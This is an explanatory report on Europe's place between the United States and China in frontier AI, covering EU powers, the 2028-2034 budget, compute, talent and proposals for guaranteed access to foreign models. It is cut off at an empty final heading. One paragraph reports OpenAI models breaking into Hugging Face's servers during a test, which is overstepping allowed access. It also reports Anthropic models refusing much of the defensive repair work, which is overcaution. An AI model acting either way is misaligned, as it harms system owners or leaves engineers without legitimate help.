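# Europe between the United States and China in advanced AI, and what a European plan for transformative AI would need

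## Frontier AI and who decides what in the European Union

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist at a given time. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the strongest of them, Chinese companies follow some months behind, and the European Union and its member states mostly use what the others have made. Whether Europe can accept this depends on how capable the systems become, how soon, and whether anyone could or would withhold them. European governments, companies and researchers disagree on all of these points. They also disagree about who in Europe should act, because the powers that matter for AI are divided between the EU's 27 national governments and its common institutions, which are mostly in Brussels.

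### Models, training and compute

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers set the parameters through training, in which software repeatedly feeds the model enormous quantities of text, images and code, measures how badly it predicts them, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Later rounds of training reward the model for following instructions and solving problems. Running the finished model is called inference. The parameters stay fixed during inference, but each user question and each step in a longer task takes more chip time.

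Both jobs need compute, the computing power supplied mainly by specialised chips in data centres. A training run ties up many chips for weeks or months and then ends. Inference continues for as long as people use the model, and its cost grows with the number of users and the difficulty of their requests. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (late 2025), a study for the research institute RAND Europe and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, Negele, Juijn and colleagues judged that models could rarely make good use of more than a few euros' worth of compute at once, but that some problems, such as finding a cure for a disease, could arguably justify more than €1 million at a time. So a country that trains no frontier model still needs a lot of compute to use one heavily, and if it has too few data centres of its own, it will run the model in somebody else's.

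The frontier also moves, so anyone who settles for a good model today will have an outdated one fairly soon. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 impressed people with fluent prose but struggled to multiply three-digit numbers. Five years later, as Negele and colleagues recount, the leading models performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

How users access a model matters as much as how capable it is. With most frontier models, the user sends a request over the internet to a data centre run by the developer or a cloud company and gets an answer back, while the model's weights (its trained parameters) stay in the data centre. The provider can raise the price, turn a customer away, change the model or end the service, and a government with authority over the provider may be able to force it to do so. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone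 with the hardware can download and run them. The developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's machines, but it can decline to publish the next version, and users still need chips and electricity to run the copy they have.

### AGI, transformative AI and a disputed word

"Frontier" is a relative term, since there is always a best model, however good or bad it is. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, is a threshold of ability. Negele and colleagues define it as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. The word "cognitive" excludes work such as plumbing and surgery, and "most" allows for some jobs that the AI still does badly.

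Others define AGI differently. OpenAI's definition refers to most economically valuable work without the word "cognitive", so it arguably includes most physical labour. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes AGI as AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Google DeepMind uses levels based on how broad a system's abilities are and what share of humans it outperforms. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as the standard and measure AI against it using a psychological theory of human cognition.

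Negele and colleagues sort the candidates into four milestones: AI that can do AI research, AI that can do the desk work of science generally, AI that can do all cognitive work, and AI that can do all work, including physical work. They think the milestones could plausibly arrive in that order, because progress is fastest where data are plentiful and a computer can check the answer, as in coding. Much office work lacks these conditions because it depends on habits and knowledge that nobody has written down.

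This is also why some authors avoid the word AGI. Two experts can agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because one has the AI researcher in mind and the other the robot. Some people have said that AGI may already exist, while others place it decades away. Without a shared definition, it is hard to tell whether they disagree about the technology or the label. Negele and colleagues keep the term because, they argue, it is now fixed in public debate and policymakers should know its different meanings.

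A common alternative is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes economies, states and militaries on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it resembles a human mind. This is arguably the better target for a government, since governments have to plan for effects. A system that automated research and little else might transform an economy without meeting most definitions of AGI. Slow organisations and old software might also hold up a system that met every definition for years. The drawback of "transformative" is that no test can confirm it in advance, and by the time it shows up in growth figures or on a battlefield, it is too late to plan for it.

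Neither is a legal term. EU law refers to "general-purpose AI models", a category with a much lower threshold. A model must show significant generality and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Negele and colleagues point out that a model can meet that description without being able to do economically valuable work.

### Who holds which power

The European Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes laws and enforces many of them, and it contains the AI Office, the department that supervises general-purpose AI models. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the national governments sit, then amend and pass the laws. The European Council is a separate body made up of the heads of state and government and a president, currently António Costa of Portugal. It sets the EU's general direction but does not pass laws. Most laws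 need a qualified majority in the Council of the EU, which means at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Every government has a veto on taxation, most foreign policy and the long-term budget.

The EU has only the powers its members have given it, and under Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union, all others stay with them. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union separates exclusive powers, where only the EU may legislate, from shared ones, where a member state may legislate to the extent that the EU has not. Trade policy is exclusive, while the internal market and energy are shared. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, rests mainly on the power over the internal market, so the EU can set conditions for a model that an American company sells in Lisbon or Warsaw. The act does not apply to AI that a government uses only for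 military, defence or national security purposes.

That gap follows from the treaties. Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union says national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Casolari (2023) also points to Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets a state protect its essential security interests in the arms trade and withhold information whose disclosure would harm those interests. He argues that the boundary has blurred, with EU and national powers mixing in fields such as trade policy, investment screening and responses to economic coercion. But armies and intelligence services remain national. The EU therefore has much of the authority it needs if frontier AI is mainly a product, but the 27 member states hold most of the authority if it is mainly a source of military power.

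Taxation is largely national too, and so is most export licensing. A common EU regulation lists the civilian goods with military uses that need a licence, but national authorities decide on the applications. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips, applies to the Dutch government when it needs permission to export one.

### The seven-year budget

The EU has worked with long-term budgets since 1988, as the Council of the EU explains in *The EU's long-term budget*. These budgets, formally called multiannual financial frameworks, currently last seven years. They cap the EU's total commitments and payments for each year, as well as its commitments in each broad policy area. The present one runs from 2021 to 2027 and comes to €1,216 billion, with another €807 billion in a separate pandemic recovery programme.

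Expectations about AI can change a lot within one of the EU's seven-year budgets. In a 2025 speech quoted by Negele and colleagues, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". By the time of the speech, she expected this to happen the following year.

The Commission proposed the budget for 2028 to 2034 in July 2025, and governments have been cutting it since. Totals are given either in current prices, which include expected inflation, or in 2025 prices, which don't. The European Parliament's briefing *Next long-term EU budget* (2026) puts the Commission's proposal at €1.76 trillion in 2025 prices, or 1.26% of the EU's gross national income, including €149.3 billion to repay pandemic debt. In current prices it is €1.99 trillion, the figure in The Brussels Times' *EUCO President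 Costa wants to cut EU budget by over €200 billion* (2026). Cyprus, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2026, put its own total into a negotiating text, the Council of the EU's *Multiannual Financial Framework (MFF) 2028-2034* (2026). Ireland followed in October and European Council President Costa in November. Reuters' *EU Leaders To Wrestle With 7-Year Budget, Seeking December Deal* (2026) gives Costa's total as €1.582 trillion without naming a price basis. It is almost certainly in 2025 prices, because it is 10% below the Commission's €1.76 trillion, and his cut in current prices is also 10%.

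| Proposal for 2028–2034 | 2025 prices | Current prices | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, July 2025 | €1.76 trillion | €1.99 trillion | European Parliament; The Brussels Times |
| Parliament's negotiators, draft, early 2026 | €1.93 trillion | – | European Parliament |
| Cyprus presidency, June 2026 | €1.73 trillion | – | Council of the EU |
| Irish presidency, October 2026 | – | €1.83 trillion | The Brussels Times |
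| Costa, November 2026 | €1.58 trillion | €1.78 trillion | Reuters; The Brussels Times |

Around €740 billion, nearly half of Costa's total, would go to farmers and poorer regions. The budget lines that bear on AI are smaller, but his plan would raise spending on competitiveness by 120% over the current budget, on defence by 232%, and on Horizon Europe, the main research programme, by 57%, according to The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026). Much of the competitiveness money would pass through a new European Competitiveness Fund that merges 14 existing schemes. The Commission wanted €234.3 billion for the fund in current prices. Parliament's industry committee backed €264.35 billion in November, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back €30b budget increase* (2026). AI would compete for that money with defence research, energy,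 raw materials and other areas.

This is why people who want public money for AI care so much about the present round. In an open letter of 15 October, *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (The54, 2026), 59 scientists and business leaders asked for a dedicated AI allocation in the fund and in the next research programme, and warned that whatever this budget leaves out "will not exist before 2035". That is somewhat overstated, because governments added €64.6 billion to the current budget halfway through, and national treasuries can spend their own money at any time. The Cypriot text would also let the EU shift up to 20% of a programme's planned total, and would set aside €2 billion a year for unforeseen needs. Still, €2 billion is very little next to the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are investing in AI infrastructure this year, according to the letter.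 A large new European programme would be hard to start in, say, 2030 if nobody had made room for it.

EU leaders have not yet agreed on a seven-year budget. They gave up early on 27 November after more than 12 hours of talks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* (2026). Germany and Sweden wanted a smaller budget with more emphasis on defence and security, while Spain and Italy wanted more for farming and the regions. Leaders will try again on 17 and 18 December. Costa wants agreement before the end of the year because France, Italy, Poland and four other members hold elections in 2027, but Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) reports serious doubt that he will get it.

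Once the 27 member states agree unanimously, Parliament must consent to the budget, which it can accept or reject but not amend. Its negotiators have already called Costa's total too low, at 0.97% of national income excluding the pandemic debt, against the 1.11% agreed in 2020, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament clashes with Council over budget cuts in long-term plan* (2026). Every member state must also ratify the decision on where the revenue comes from. The laws behind each programme are due in 2027, so that spending can start in January 2028. If the talks overrun, the treaty carries forward the spending limits from the final year of the current budget, which would keep the EU running, but new programmes would have to wait.

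### Which Europe, and four positions

The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020, so the EU does not include two organisations important to frontier AI. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's frontier models, has its headquarters in London, although its parent company, Alphabet, is American. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, belongs to the British government. The Commission cannot direct it, and EU governments see its unpublished findings only if the British government shares them. "Europe" means the EU in discussions of law, the budget or the AI Act, but it often includes Britain in discussions of talent, laboratories or defence. The claim that "Europe has no frontier laboratory" is much easier to defend if Britain is excluded.

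Opinion on what Europe should do divides into four broad positions. Advocates of guaranteed access want arrangements with foreign companies and governments that make it hard for either to cut Europe off from frontier AI. Others want Europe to build its own frontier models, which would mean catching up, and think no such arrangement can replace a system under European control. Supporters of adoption first would focus on helping European industry and public services use AI well, whoever makes it. A fourth group wants Europe to use its market and diplomacy to secure rules and international agreements that shape how everyone, including the Americans and the Chinese, develops AI.

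## Where Europe stands between the United States and China

Each of the four positions assumes something about how far behind Europe is, and in what. Negele and colleagues compiled the fullest comparison in late 2025, mostly from other people's data. Several of their figures were already a year or more old, but the comparison is a usable baseline.

| | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
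| Lag of the best models behind the frontier | none | 3–6 months | 6–12 months |
| Notable AI models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | 3 |
| Share of AI compute | about 75% | 14% | nearly 5% (EU) |
| Share of AI start-up funding, first half of 2024 | – | – | about 6% (EU) |
| Industrial electricity price, 2023 | – | – | 158% above the US price (EU) |
| Where top AI researchers worked, 2022 | a majority | about 12% | about 8% (continent), 8% (UK) |

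The three European models exclude those of the American-owned Google DeepMind in London. With them, Europe would look better on the first two rows.

### Models

In late 2025 Europe's best model was Magistral Medium, made by Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023 by former employees of Google DeepMind and Meta. Magistral scored 75.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad academic knowledge, compared with 85.1% for China's DeepSeek V3.1 and 88% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. It cost $2–5 per million tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill), while DeepSeek's model cost $0.50–2.

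Mistral has since released a much larger model, Large 4. It has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active at a time, and Mistral trained it in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own data centres, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). The company opened a preview on 6 October, then gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback on the results. It published the weights at the end of the month.

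Mistral's figures show that those three weeks raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28% to 41%. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this score ties Large 4 with GLM-5.3, a Chinese model previously considered the best open-weight model in the world. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which is not open, scored 60.9%.

Large 4 looks strongest in coding. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations, covering office work, science, factual knowledge and coding, into an Intelligence Index. Its page *Mistral* lists the finished Large 4 at 26 and the October preview at 25, so the extra training that added 13 points on the coding test added one point to the index. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (November 2026), also from Artificial Analysis, lists Anthropic's latest model at 65. The company sometimes revises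 its tests, so scores from different weeks may not be exactly comparable, but a revision is unlikely to explain a 39-point gap.

Large 4 is still a big step for Mistral, whose previous flagship, Medium 3.5, scores 5 on the same index. Artificial Analysis puts the average cost of running Large 4 at $2.06 per task, down from $4.21 for the preview. Nolan reported that the preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. If those models' prices haven't changed, Large 4 probably still costs about twice as much.

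The other general measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 Code, released in June 2026, scores 150 in Epoch AI's table, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, released eight months earlier. By June, OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 161, and in November *The Epoch Brief* put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174.

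That table predates Large 4, so Europe's place on the scale has to be estimated indirectly. Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Large 4 matches the best open models at coding, but Artificial Analysis rated the preview's general ability about equal to that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, neither of which is at the frontier. Europe's lag is therefore probably longer than four months. The old estimate of six to 12 months still looks reasonable, though the lag may be longer for work other than coding.

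A small American lead when people judge single answers is compatible with a Chinese lag of several months on long and difficult tasks. Arena's ratings come from people who compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The Next Web (2026) reports that, as of March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and a model from China's ByteDance scored 1,464. If the ratings work like those in chess, this 39-point lead means that voters would choose the American model about 56% of the time. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index Report gives the gap as 2.7%, the figure usually cited in claims that China has almost caught up. That percentage seems to be the 39-point difference divided by the lower score, which means little because the zero on such a scale is arbitrary.

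China is also producing more models. The same Stanford report counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones, according to a summary by Caixin Global (2026). The previous edition, which is the source of the 2024 row in the table above, counted 40 American models and 15 Chinese ones.

### Compute and cloud services

The 5% figure for compute needs the most caution. Negele and colleagues took it from a dataset that includes only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers. The dataset covers government machines more fully than private ones and leaves out all computing outside supercomputers. These gaps probably overstate Europe's share, since public money pays for many of Europe's largest machines while private companies own most of America's. The figure also counts machines by location, so a data centre in Ireland counts as European even if an American company owns it and decides who may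 use it.

Brussels Signal's February commentary *Europe’s unbreakable dependency on American AI* (2026) gives a newer but no more precise estimate, putting Europe at 5–10% of the world's AI compute. Construction plans are a better guide to where the shares are heading. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were planning to spend about $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to the same commentary. In 2025, the large American cloud companies had announced almost €300 billion.

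European plans are much smaller. Negele and colleagues list €20 billion for the EU's planned AI gigafactories and €109 billion for AI infrastructure in France. The EU hopes to triple its stock of data centres within five to seven years, but American capacity may triple between 2023 and 2027. On those numbers, Europe's share of capacity would stay flat or fall even though it would build a great deal.

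Mistral trained Large 4 on a cluster that draws 10 megawatts, while the data centres that OpenAI is building under its Stargate project need about 7 gigawatts, or 700 times as much. Even with such a small cluster, Mistral matched the best open Chinese model at coding, which suggests that a company can compete to some extent without a giant data centre. But companies also need chips to serve customers and test ideas for the next model, and Mistral is much weaker in these areas. It is investing €1.2 billion in data centres in Sweden, according to The Decoder.

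Compute increasingly determines who has good training data, too. Developers once relied mostly on text, images and code from the internet. They now also use models to generate and filter large amounts of synthetic data, which requires chips. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, European companies also generally cannot reuse personal data for AI training without a fresh legal basis. In June 2024 Meta paused AI training on European data after complaints from an Austrian privacy group and intervention by the Irish regulator. The EU once hoped that data from its factories and hospitals would make up for this, but Negele and colleagues found these data scattered across sectors and largely unused.

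Europeans can rent foreign compute, and most do. Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, estimates that European providers hold about 15% of the European cloud market, down from 29% in 2017. Most of the rest belongs to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These three companies built early and on a huge scale, and moving a company's data and software from one cloud to another is expensive, so customers tend to stay. AI may make them more likely to stay, since a firm that already keeps its records with Microsoft will find it easiest to buy its AI there.

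Negele and colleagues accept that renting works for now, but say it entrenches the American providers and may leave European customers waiting when chips are scarce, because someone else decides who gets them first. They add that distant data centres respond too slowly for some factory robots and vehicles, though an American-owned data centre in Frankfurt would solve that problem as well as a German-owned one.

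### Money, electricity and researchers

Investors put more than $35 billion into AI start-ups worldwide in the first half of 2024, and about 6% of it, some $2 billion, went to the EU. In September 2026, Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral described the round in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* as the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. The round is modest by American standards. It equals a little over 1% of private AI investment in the United States, which Stanford's 2026 report puts at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global.

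Some of the money came from outside Europe. Samsung of South Korea led the round alongside the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Swedish investment firm EQT manages, and PSG Equity, an existing investor. Nvidia and several American venture-capital firms also took part. Europe has long had too few large investors. Pension funds are among the few investors that can wait a decade for a return, but EU pension assets came to about 32% of GDP in 2022, compared with 142% in the United States and 100% in Britain. According to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, cited by Negele and colleagues, 30% of European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved abroad, mostly to the United States.

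European industry paid 158% more for electricity than American industry did in 2023, or about 2.6 times as much. The gap may be smaller today, because the gas crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine was still recent then. European industry also paid 345% more for gas that year. Some difference is likely to last, because Europe imports much of its fossil fuel while the United States is a net exporter of energy.

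Delay may be a bigger obstacle than price, because chips make up most of the cost of an AI data centre and lose value quickly, even before the centre has a grid connection. Approval for a new data centre in Europe takes about 48 months on average. A developer who applied when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would be getting permission about now. Europe's grids are also largely national, with bottlenecks at the borders, so surplus power in one country can't always reach a data centre in another.

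The figures on researchers are older still. About 47% of the world's top-tier AI researchers come from China, but in 2022 most of the elite, including many Europeans, worked for American organisations. Continental Europe had about 8% of them, roughly as many as Britain alone. The EU has plenty of people who can use basic AI methods in ordinary software jobs, but Negele and colleagues report fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates per vacancy for advanced AI engineers. The advanced engineers it has are also scattered. The only EU cities among the world's top 25 AI hubs are Amsterdam, Berlin and Paris, while London is eighth.

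Talent is the one input where the trend may favour Europe. The flow of AI talent into the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford figures reported by The Next Web. In a 2025 poll by the journal *Nature*, 75% of the American scientists who responded were considering leaving the country. Unhappy scientists are more likely to answer such a poll, and few people who consider emigrating do so. A smaller inflow also doesn't mean that researchers already in America are leaving. But someone deciding where to start a career is more likely to consider Paris today than in 2017, and Mistral's founders left American companies to build their own in Europe.

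The gap between Europe and the United States is smaller in business adoption of AI than in any of these inputs, at least in surveys. This is one reason some people would start with adoption.

### What a lag of a few months costs

In mid-2025 OpenAI's annualised revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by 12) was $10 billion, while Mistral was expected to earn $60 million for the full year. Negele and colleagues see this as evidence that AI is a winner-takes-most market, because OpenAI's sales were more than 100 times Mistral's although its models were only a few months ahead.

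A small lead in ability might bring in a lot of money. Many valuable tasks consist of a long series of steps, and small differences in reliability multiply. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%, the first will finish a 50-step task without an error about 61% of the time, and the second about 36%. A customer who has to check and repair the failures will pay much more for the first. Customers can also often switch models by changing a few lines of code, so they have little reason to stay with a slightly worse one. And any model a few months behind must compete with free open-weight ones, which limits what its maker can charge. The leader then spends its larger income on chips and researchers to develop its next model.

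Still, the lag can't explain the whole difference in revenue. OpenAI also had a famous consumer product, a partnership with Microsoft and far more chips for serving customers. And Mistral has grown quickly even though its models were well behind the frontier. Its annualised revenue passed $400 million in February 2026, up from $20 million a year before, according to The Decoder. Many of its customers were evidently paying for something other than the highest-scoring model, such as the ability to run a model on their own machines, outside American control. Mistral now has more than 125 large corporate clients, including Airbus and HSBC.

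In April, Mistral forecast monthly revenue of $80 million by the end of the year, equivalent to $960 million a year (Deutscher, 2026, *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*). OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). If Mistral meets its forecast, OpenAI will be earning about 50 times as much, a much smaller multiple than in 2025. But the gap in dollars, the currency in which chips are priced, will have grown from about $10 billion to $49 billion.

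Europe's lag may also grow once AI does much of the work of improving AI. If a European company stays six months behind while the leader's progress doubles in speed, those six months will contain as much progress as a year did before, and the European model will be twice as far behind in ability. The delay could lengthen too, because a leading company can use its newest model for research before selling it, while its rivals have only their own weaker models or whatever the leader has released. Negele and colleagues think this makes the gap more likely to widen than to close.

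But followers have advantages too. Copying a method that works takes fewer resources than discovering it, and followers can study open-weight models and buy access to the leader's released ones. Chinese developers were more than a year behind American ones in 2022 but only a few months behind by 2025, with less than a fifth of America's measured compute. However, they narrowed the gap while human researchers did most of the work, and China has many researchers. If AI systems can do that work, the number of chips available to run them and test their ideas will matter more, and a shortage of chips is Europe's greatest weakness. How soon this might happen is disputed.

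### What Washington and Beijing want from other countries

The American government wants other countries to use American AI. In America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the Trump administration proposed to export the full set of chips, models, software and standards to countries willing to join an American-led AI alliance. It reasoned that countries unable to buy from the United States would turn to China. The administration also wanted its partners to adopt controls like its own on sales of sensitive technology to rivals, and was prepared to use tariffs and American export laws that apply abroad against those that undercut its controls.

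The United States' agreement with the United Arab Emirates is one example of such a bargain. According to Negele and colleagues, the Emirates could be allowed to import up to 500,000 advanced AI chips a year for a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In return, they would invest in American data centres on a comparable scale and align their security standards with American ones. Britain's technology agreement with the United States involves £31 billion of investment in British AI infrastructure. Both partners get a lot of computing power, but much of the technology in it remains subject to American law.

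American policy also aims to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands, which can conflict with its first aim. Nolan reported that in June 2026 an American export-control order made Anthropic withdraw two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for almost three weeks. A European company that had followed the Action Plan's advice and built its work around American AI would have had reason to regret doing so.

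China presents itself as the alternative to this. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government opposed exclusive groups of countries, technological monopolies and the disruption of AI supply chains by unilateral coercion. The initiative was obviously aimed at the United States, though it didn't name it. Three days after the American plan came out, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI risked becoming an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. He proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and offered to share Chinese technology, especially with developing countries.

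These statements serve Chinese interests. A country that rejects American restrictions remains open to Chinese companies, and a new international body based on Chinese proposals would give Beijing more say over the rules. China has less hardware to offer than the United States. Huawei reportedly made only about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while Chinese firms imported roughly a million American ones in 2024. China's most useful offer to foreigners so far is its open-weight models, which are free to download.

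During a test in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the platform where developers share open models. Hugging Face's engineers first tried to respond with Anthropic's models, but safety guardrails made those models refuse much of the work, according to Nolan. The engineers then switched to an open model from China's Z.ai.

Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, doubts that companies can rely on Chinese models. He told Nolan that future ones might fall under export controls, and that a developer could adjust a model to leak a customer's secrets. Mistral sells competing models, but both risks are plausible. China has used trade dependencies for political ends, and it has given Russia material support during the war in Ukraine. A European government could reasonably let a company use a Chinese model to repair a server and still not want one in its defence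 ministry.

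## The case for securing guaranteed access to foreign frontier AI

Advocates of guaranteed access expect the best AI models to remain foreign for years, and they want to make it hard for anyone to cut Europe off from them. The fullest version of their case is *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, which Monika Schnitzer, Daniel Privitera and a large group of colleagues published on 14 September 2026. Schnitzer chairs Germany's Council of Economic Experts, and Privitera works at the KIRA Center, a small Berlin think tank that studies the risks and effects of AI.

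### Who wrote the strategy, and what they left out

Schnitzer and a colleague were among the 14 members of their council, which reviewed drafts and gave advice. Other members included Philippe Aghion and Daron Acemoglu, both Nobel laureates in economics; Margrethe Vestager, a former executive vice-president of the Commission; Leo Varadkar, a former Irish prime minister; and Yoshua Bengio. Seven research leads did most of the drafting between May and September. One was Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who has also argued for access deals under his own name.

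A few people from industry commented on drafts, but they had no vote or veto, and the others were free to ignore their comments. The project took no money from companies, governments or EU institutions. Nič (2026) notes in *Evropa a špičková AI* that, according to Germany's lobbying register, the KIRA Center received just under €200,000 in donations last year, so it is hardly a powerful lobby. The strategy is not a consensus document, so Acemoglu's name on the list doesn't show which of the 40-odd recommendations he agrees with.

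The group chose not to cover military AI, business adoption of AI, the distribution of the gains, or AI's effects on the environment and education, among other topics. Leaving out adoption and military AI weakens the case for access, because a country gains little from securing the best models if it barely uses them, and an argument that rests partly on security is incomplete without the armed forces.

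### Why the authors put access first

The argument starts from four claims that its proponents call contestable: transformative AI may arrive within a few years, access to the best models will then be essential to prosperity and sovereignty, Europe has not reliably secured that access, and Europe will therefore depend on what foreign governments and companies decide.

Someone who thinks transformative AI is decades away may see no need for such a plan. The authors reply that it will be too late to start preparing once it arrives, since data centres take years to build and institutions change even more slowly. Nič points out that much of what they recommend, such as faster permits and better cyber defences, would be useful anyway. That is less true of the data centres. If demand for AI disappoints, their owners, which under this plan would often be American companies, will be left with a lot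 of idle chips.

It is less obvious why Europe would need the best models when it could use those from six months ago. The strategy's commercial evidence is that the market pays about a hundred times as much for access to American frontier models as for a European "fast follower". This shows that customers strongly prefer frontier models when they can get them, but not how much a factory would lose if it had to use the next best model. Model quality also probably explains only part of the difference, as with the revenues of OpenAI and Mistral.

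The defensive case seems stronger to me than the commercial one, and it is easier to state without any forecast of growth.

If attackers have a model that finds software flaws older models miss, defenders with an older model will learn about those flaws when they are attacked. In April 2026, Anthropic first gave Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, to selected American partners so that they could prepare. The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model only after a delay (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026).

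Europe could lose access to frontier AI even if nobody is hostile to it. Compute is scarce, and AI companies can sell all they have without serving Europeans. They will serve customers at home first if their government insists or if they see an advantage in it. The American order of June 2026 was not aimed at Europe, but European users lost access to two models. According to Nič, China is considering similar restrictions on its own models.

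Europe could avoid the problem by building its own frontier models, but the authors estimate that a serious attempt would cost roughly €800 billion over the first three years, and think a half-hearted one would probably be the worst option. They prefer what they call managed dependence. Similarly, Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that countries can go wrong either by assuming that AI will be available everywhere, which leaves them scrambling for access at the last minute, or by concluding that they must build their own.

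### What a guarantee could consist of

The strategy's main proposal is a trade called compute for access. American and Chinese companies are short of data centre sites that can be connected to the grid quickly. France, Scandinavia and the Iberian peninsula have cheap electricity, and Germany and Poland have old industrial sites with large grid connections. A host country would offer a site and a fast permit. In return, the company would sign a contract giving European customers the same access to its models as customers in its home country, including to restricted programmes like the one for Mythos. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht asked for access "at least at parity with the US commercial market".

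A promise of parity, meaning that a company treats Europeans and Americans alike, would not have protected European access after the June order. Anthropic responded by switching the two models off for everyone, which would not have breached such a promise. Parity also gives Europe no claim to a model that a company keeps for its own research. And if a government forbids a company to serve foreigners, a European court can at best award damages, probably long after the customer needed the model.

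The data centre is supposed to make the contract enforceable. It would cost tens of billions of euros and stand on European soil, and a company that broke its promise could lose its favourable electricity supply or, in an extreme case, its chips. Economists who study foreign investment call this an obsolescing bargain. A mining company can dictate terms before it digs, but the host government has more bargaining power once the mine is built. However, a mine can last for decades, while AI chips lose most of their value in a few years, so Europe's leverage would weaken unless the company kept installing new ones. Companies can also foresee the risk of seizure, and would presumably ask for legal protection against it before they built anything.

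Whether a company agrees also depends on what else the host needs. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the United Arab Emirates could not ask for much, because persuading Washington to let it import the chips was already difficult. European countries may be in a better position, but they would still be hosting American technology. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) notes that in January the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the Commerce Department license remote access to American technology. If the bill became law, renting American chips could require permission, as buying them can.

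A stronger guarantee would put the model's weights in European data centres. The model would then keep running if a cable failed or the developer's American data centres were full. But if the developer held the encryption keys, it could still deliberately cut off access by locking the model. An independent custodian could instead hold a copy of the model and release it to European users if the developer withdrew service, but few companies would willingly risk their most valuable secret this way.

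New security technology might make them more willing. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a standard from the company OPAQUE that ties weights to approved machines, so that a stolen copy would be useless elsewhere. The public demonstration used synthetic evidence rather than real chips, so it is too early to rely on the standard. The lock could also work against Europe, since whoever approves the hardware can presumably withdraw approval. Even a copy that nobody could lock would gradually fall behind the frontier, though it would give Europe some months to find a substitute.

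Only an agreement between governments would bind the government that might order a cut-off, since contracts and hosted weights bind only companies. A treaty could promise European users the same treatment as Americans, or at least notice and consultation before any restriction. But trade agreements usually let a country do whatever it considers necessary for its essential security, and a government withholding frontier AI would most likely cite that reason. A country can also leave a treaty. In an interview summarized in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht advises Europeans to deal with the AI companies rather than the American government.

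Europeans could also buy access together. The Record reports that the Commission is exploring joint procurement and preparing a blueprint with criteria for who should get access to restricted models, including public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and security researchers. The blueprint would also set out what the EU does if a provider or foreign government cuts off a model. A large joint order might get Europe a better price and earlier access. It would help less when sellers don't have enough chips to serve all their customers, and if a single contract covered all 27 countries, they could all lose access at once if it failed.

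The last form is mutual dependence. If American AI companies need something from Europe, such as ASML's chipmaking machines, cutting Europe off becomes risky for them as well. *The Future's Not Set*, an essay by the blogger guywj, proposes that countries outside the two leading powers pool such chokepoints and bargain jointly for access before they consider a huge project of their own. The Centre for Future Generations' *The geopolitics of AGI* is more doubtful, because using these chokepoints is politically sensitive and partners may worry about spreading more powerful AI.

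### The first actions and the 15% target

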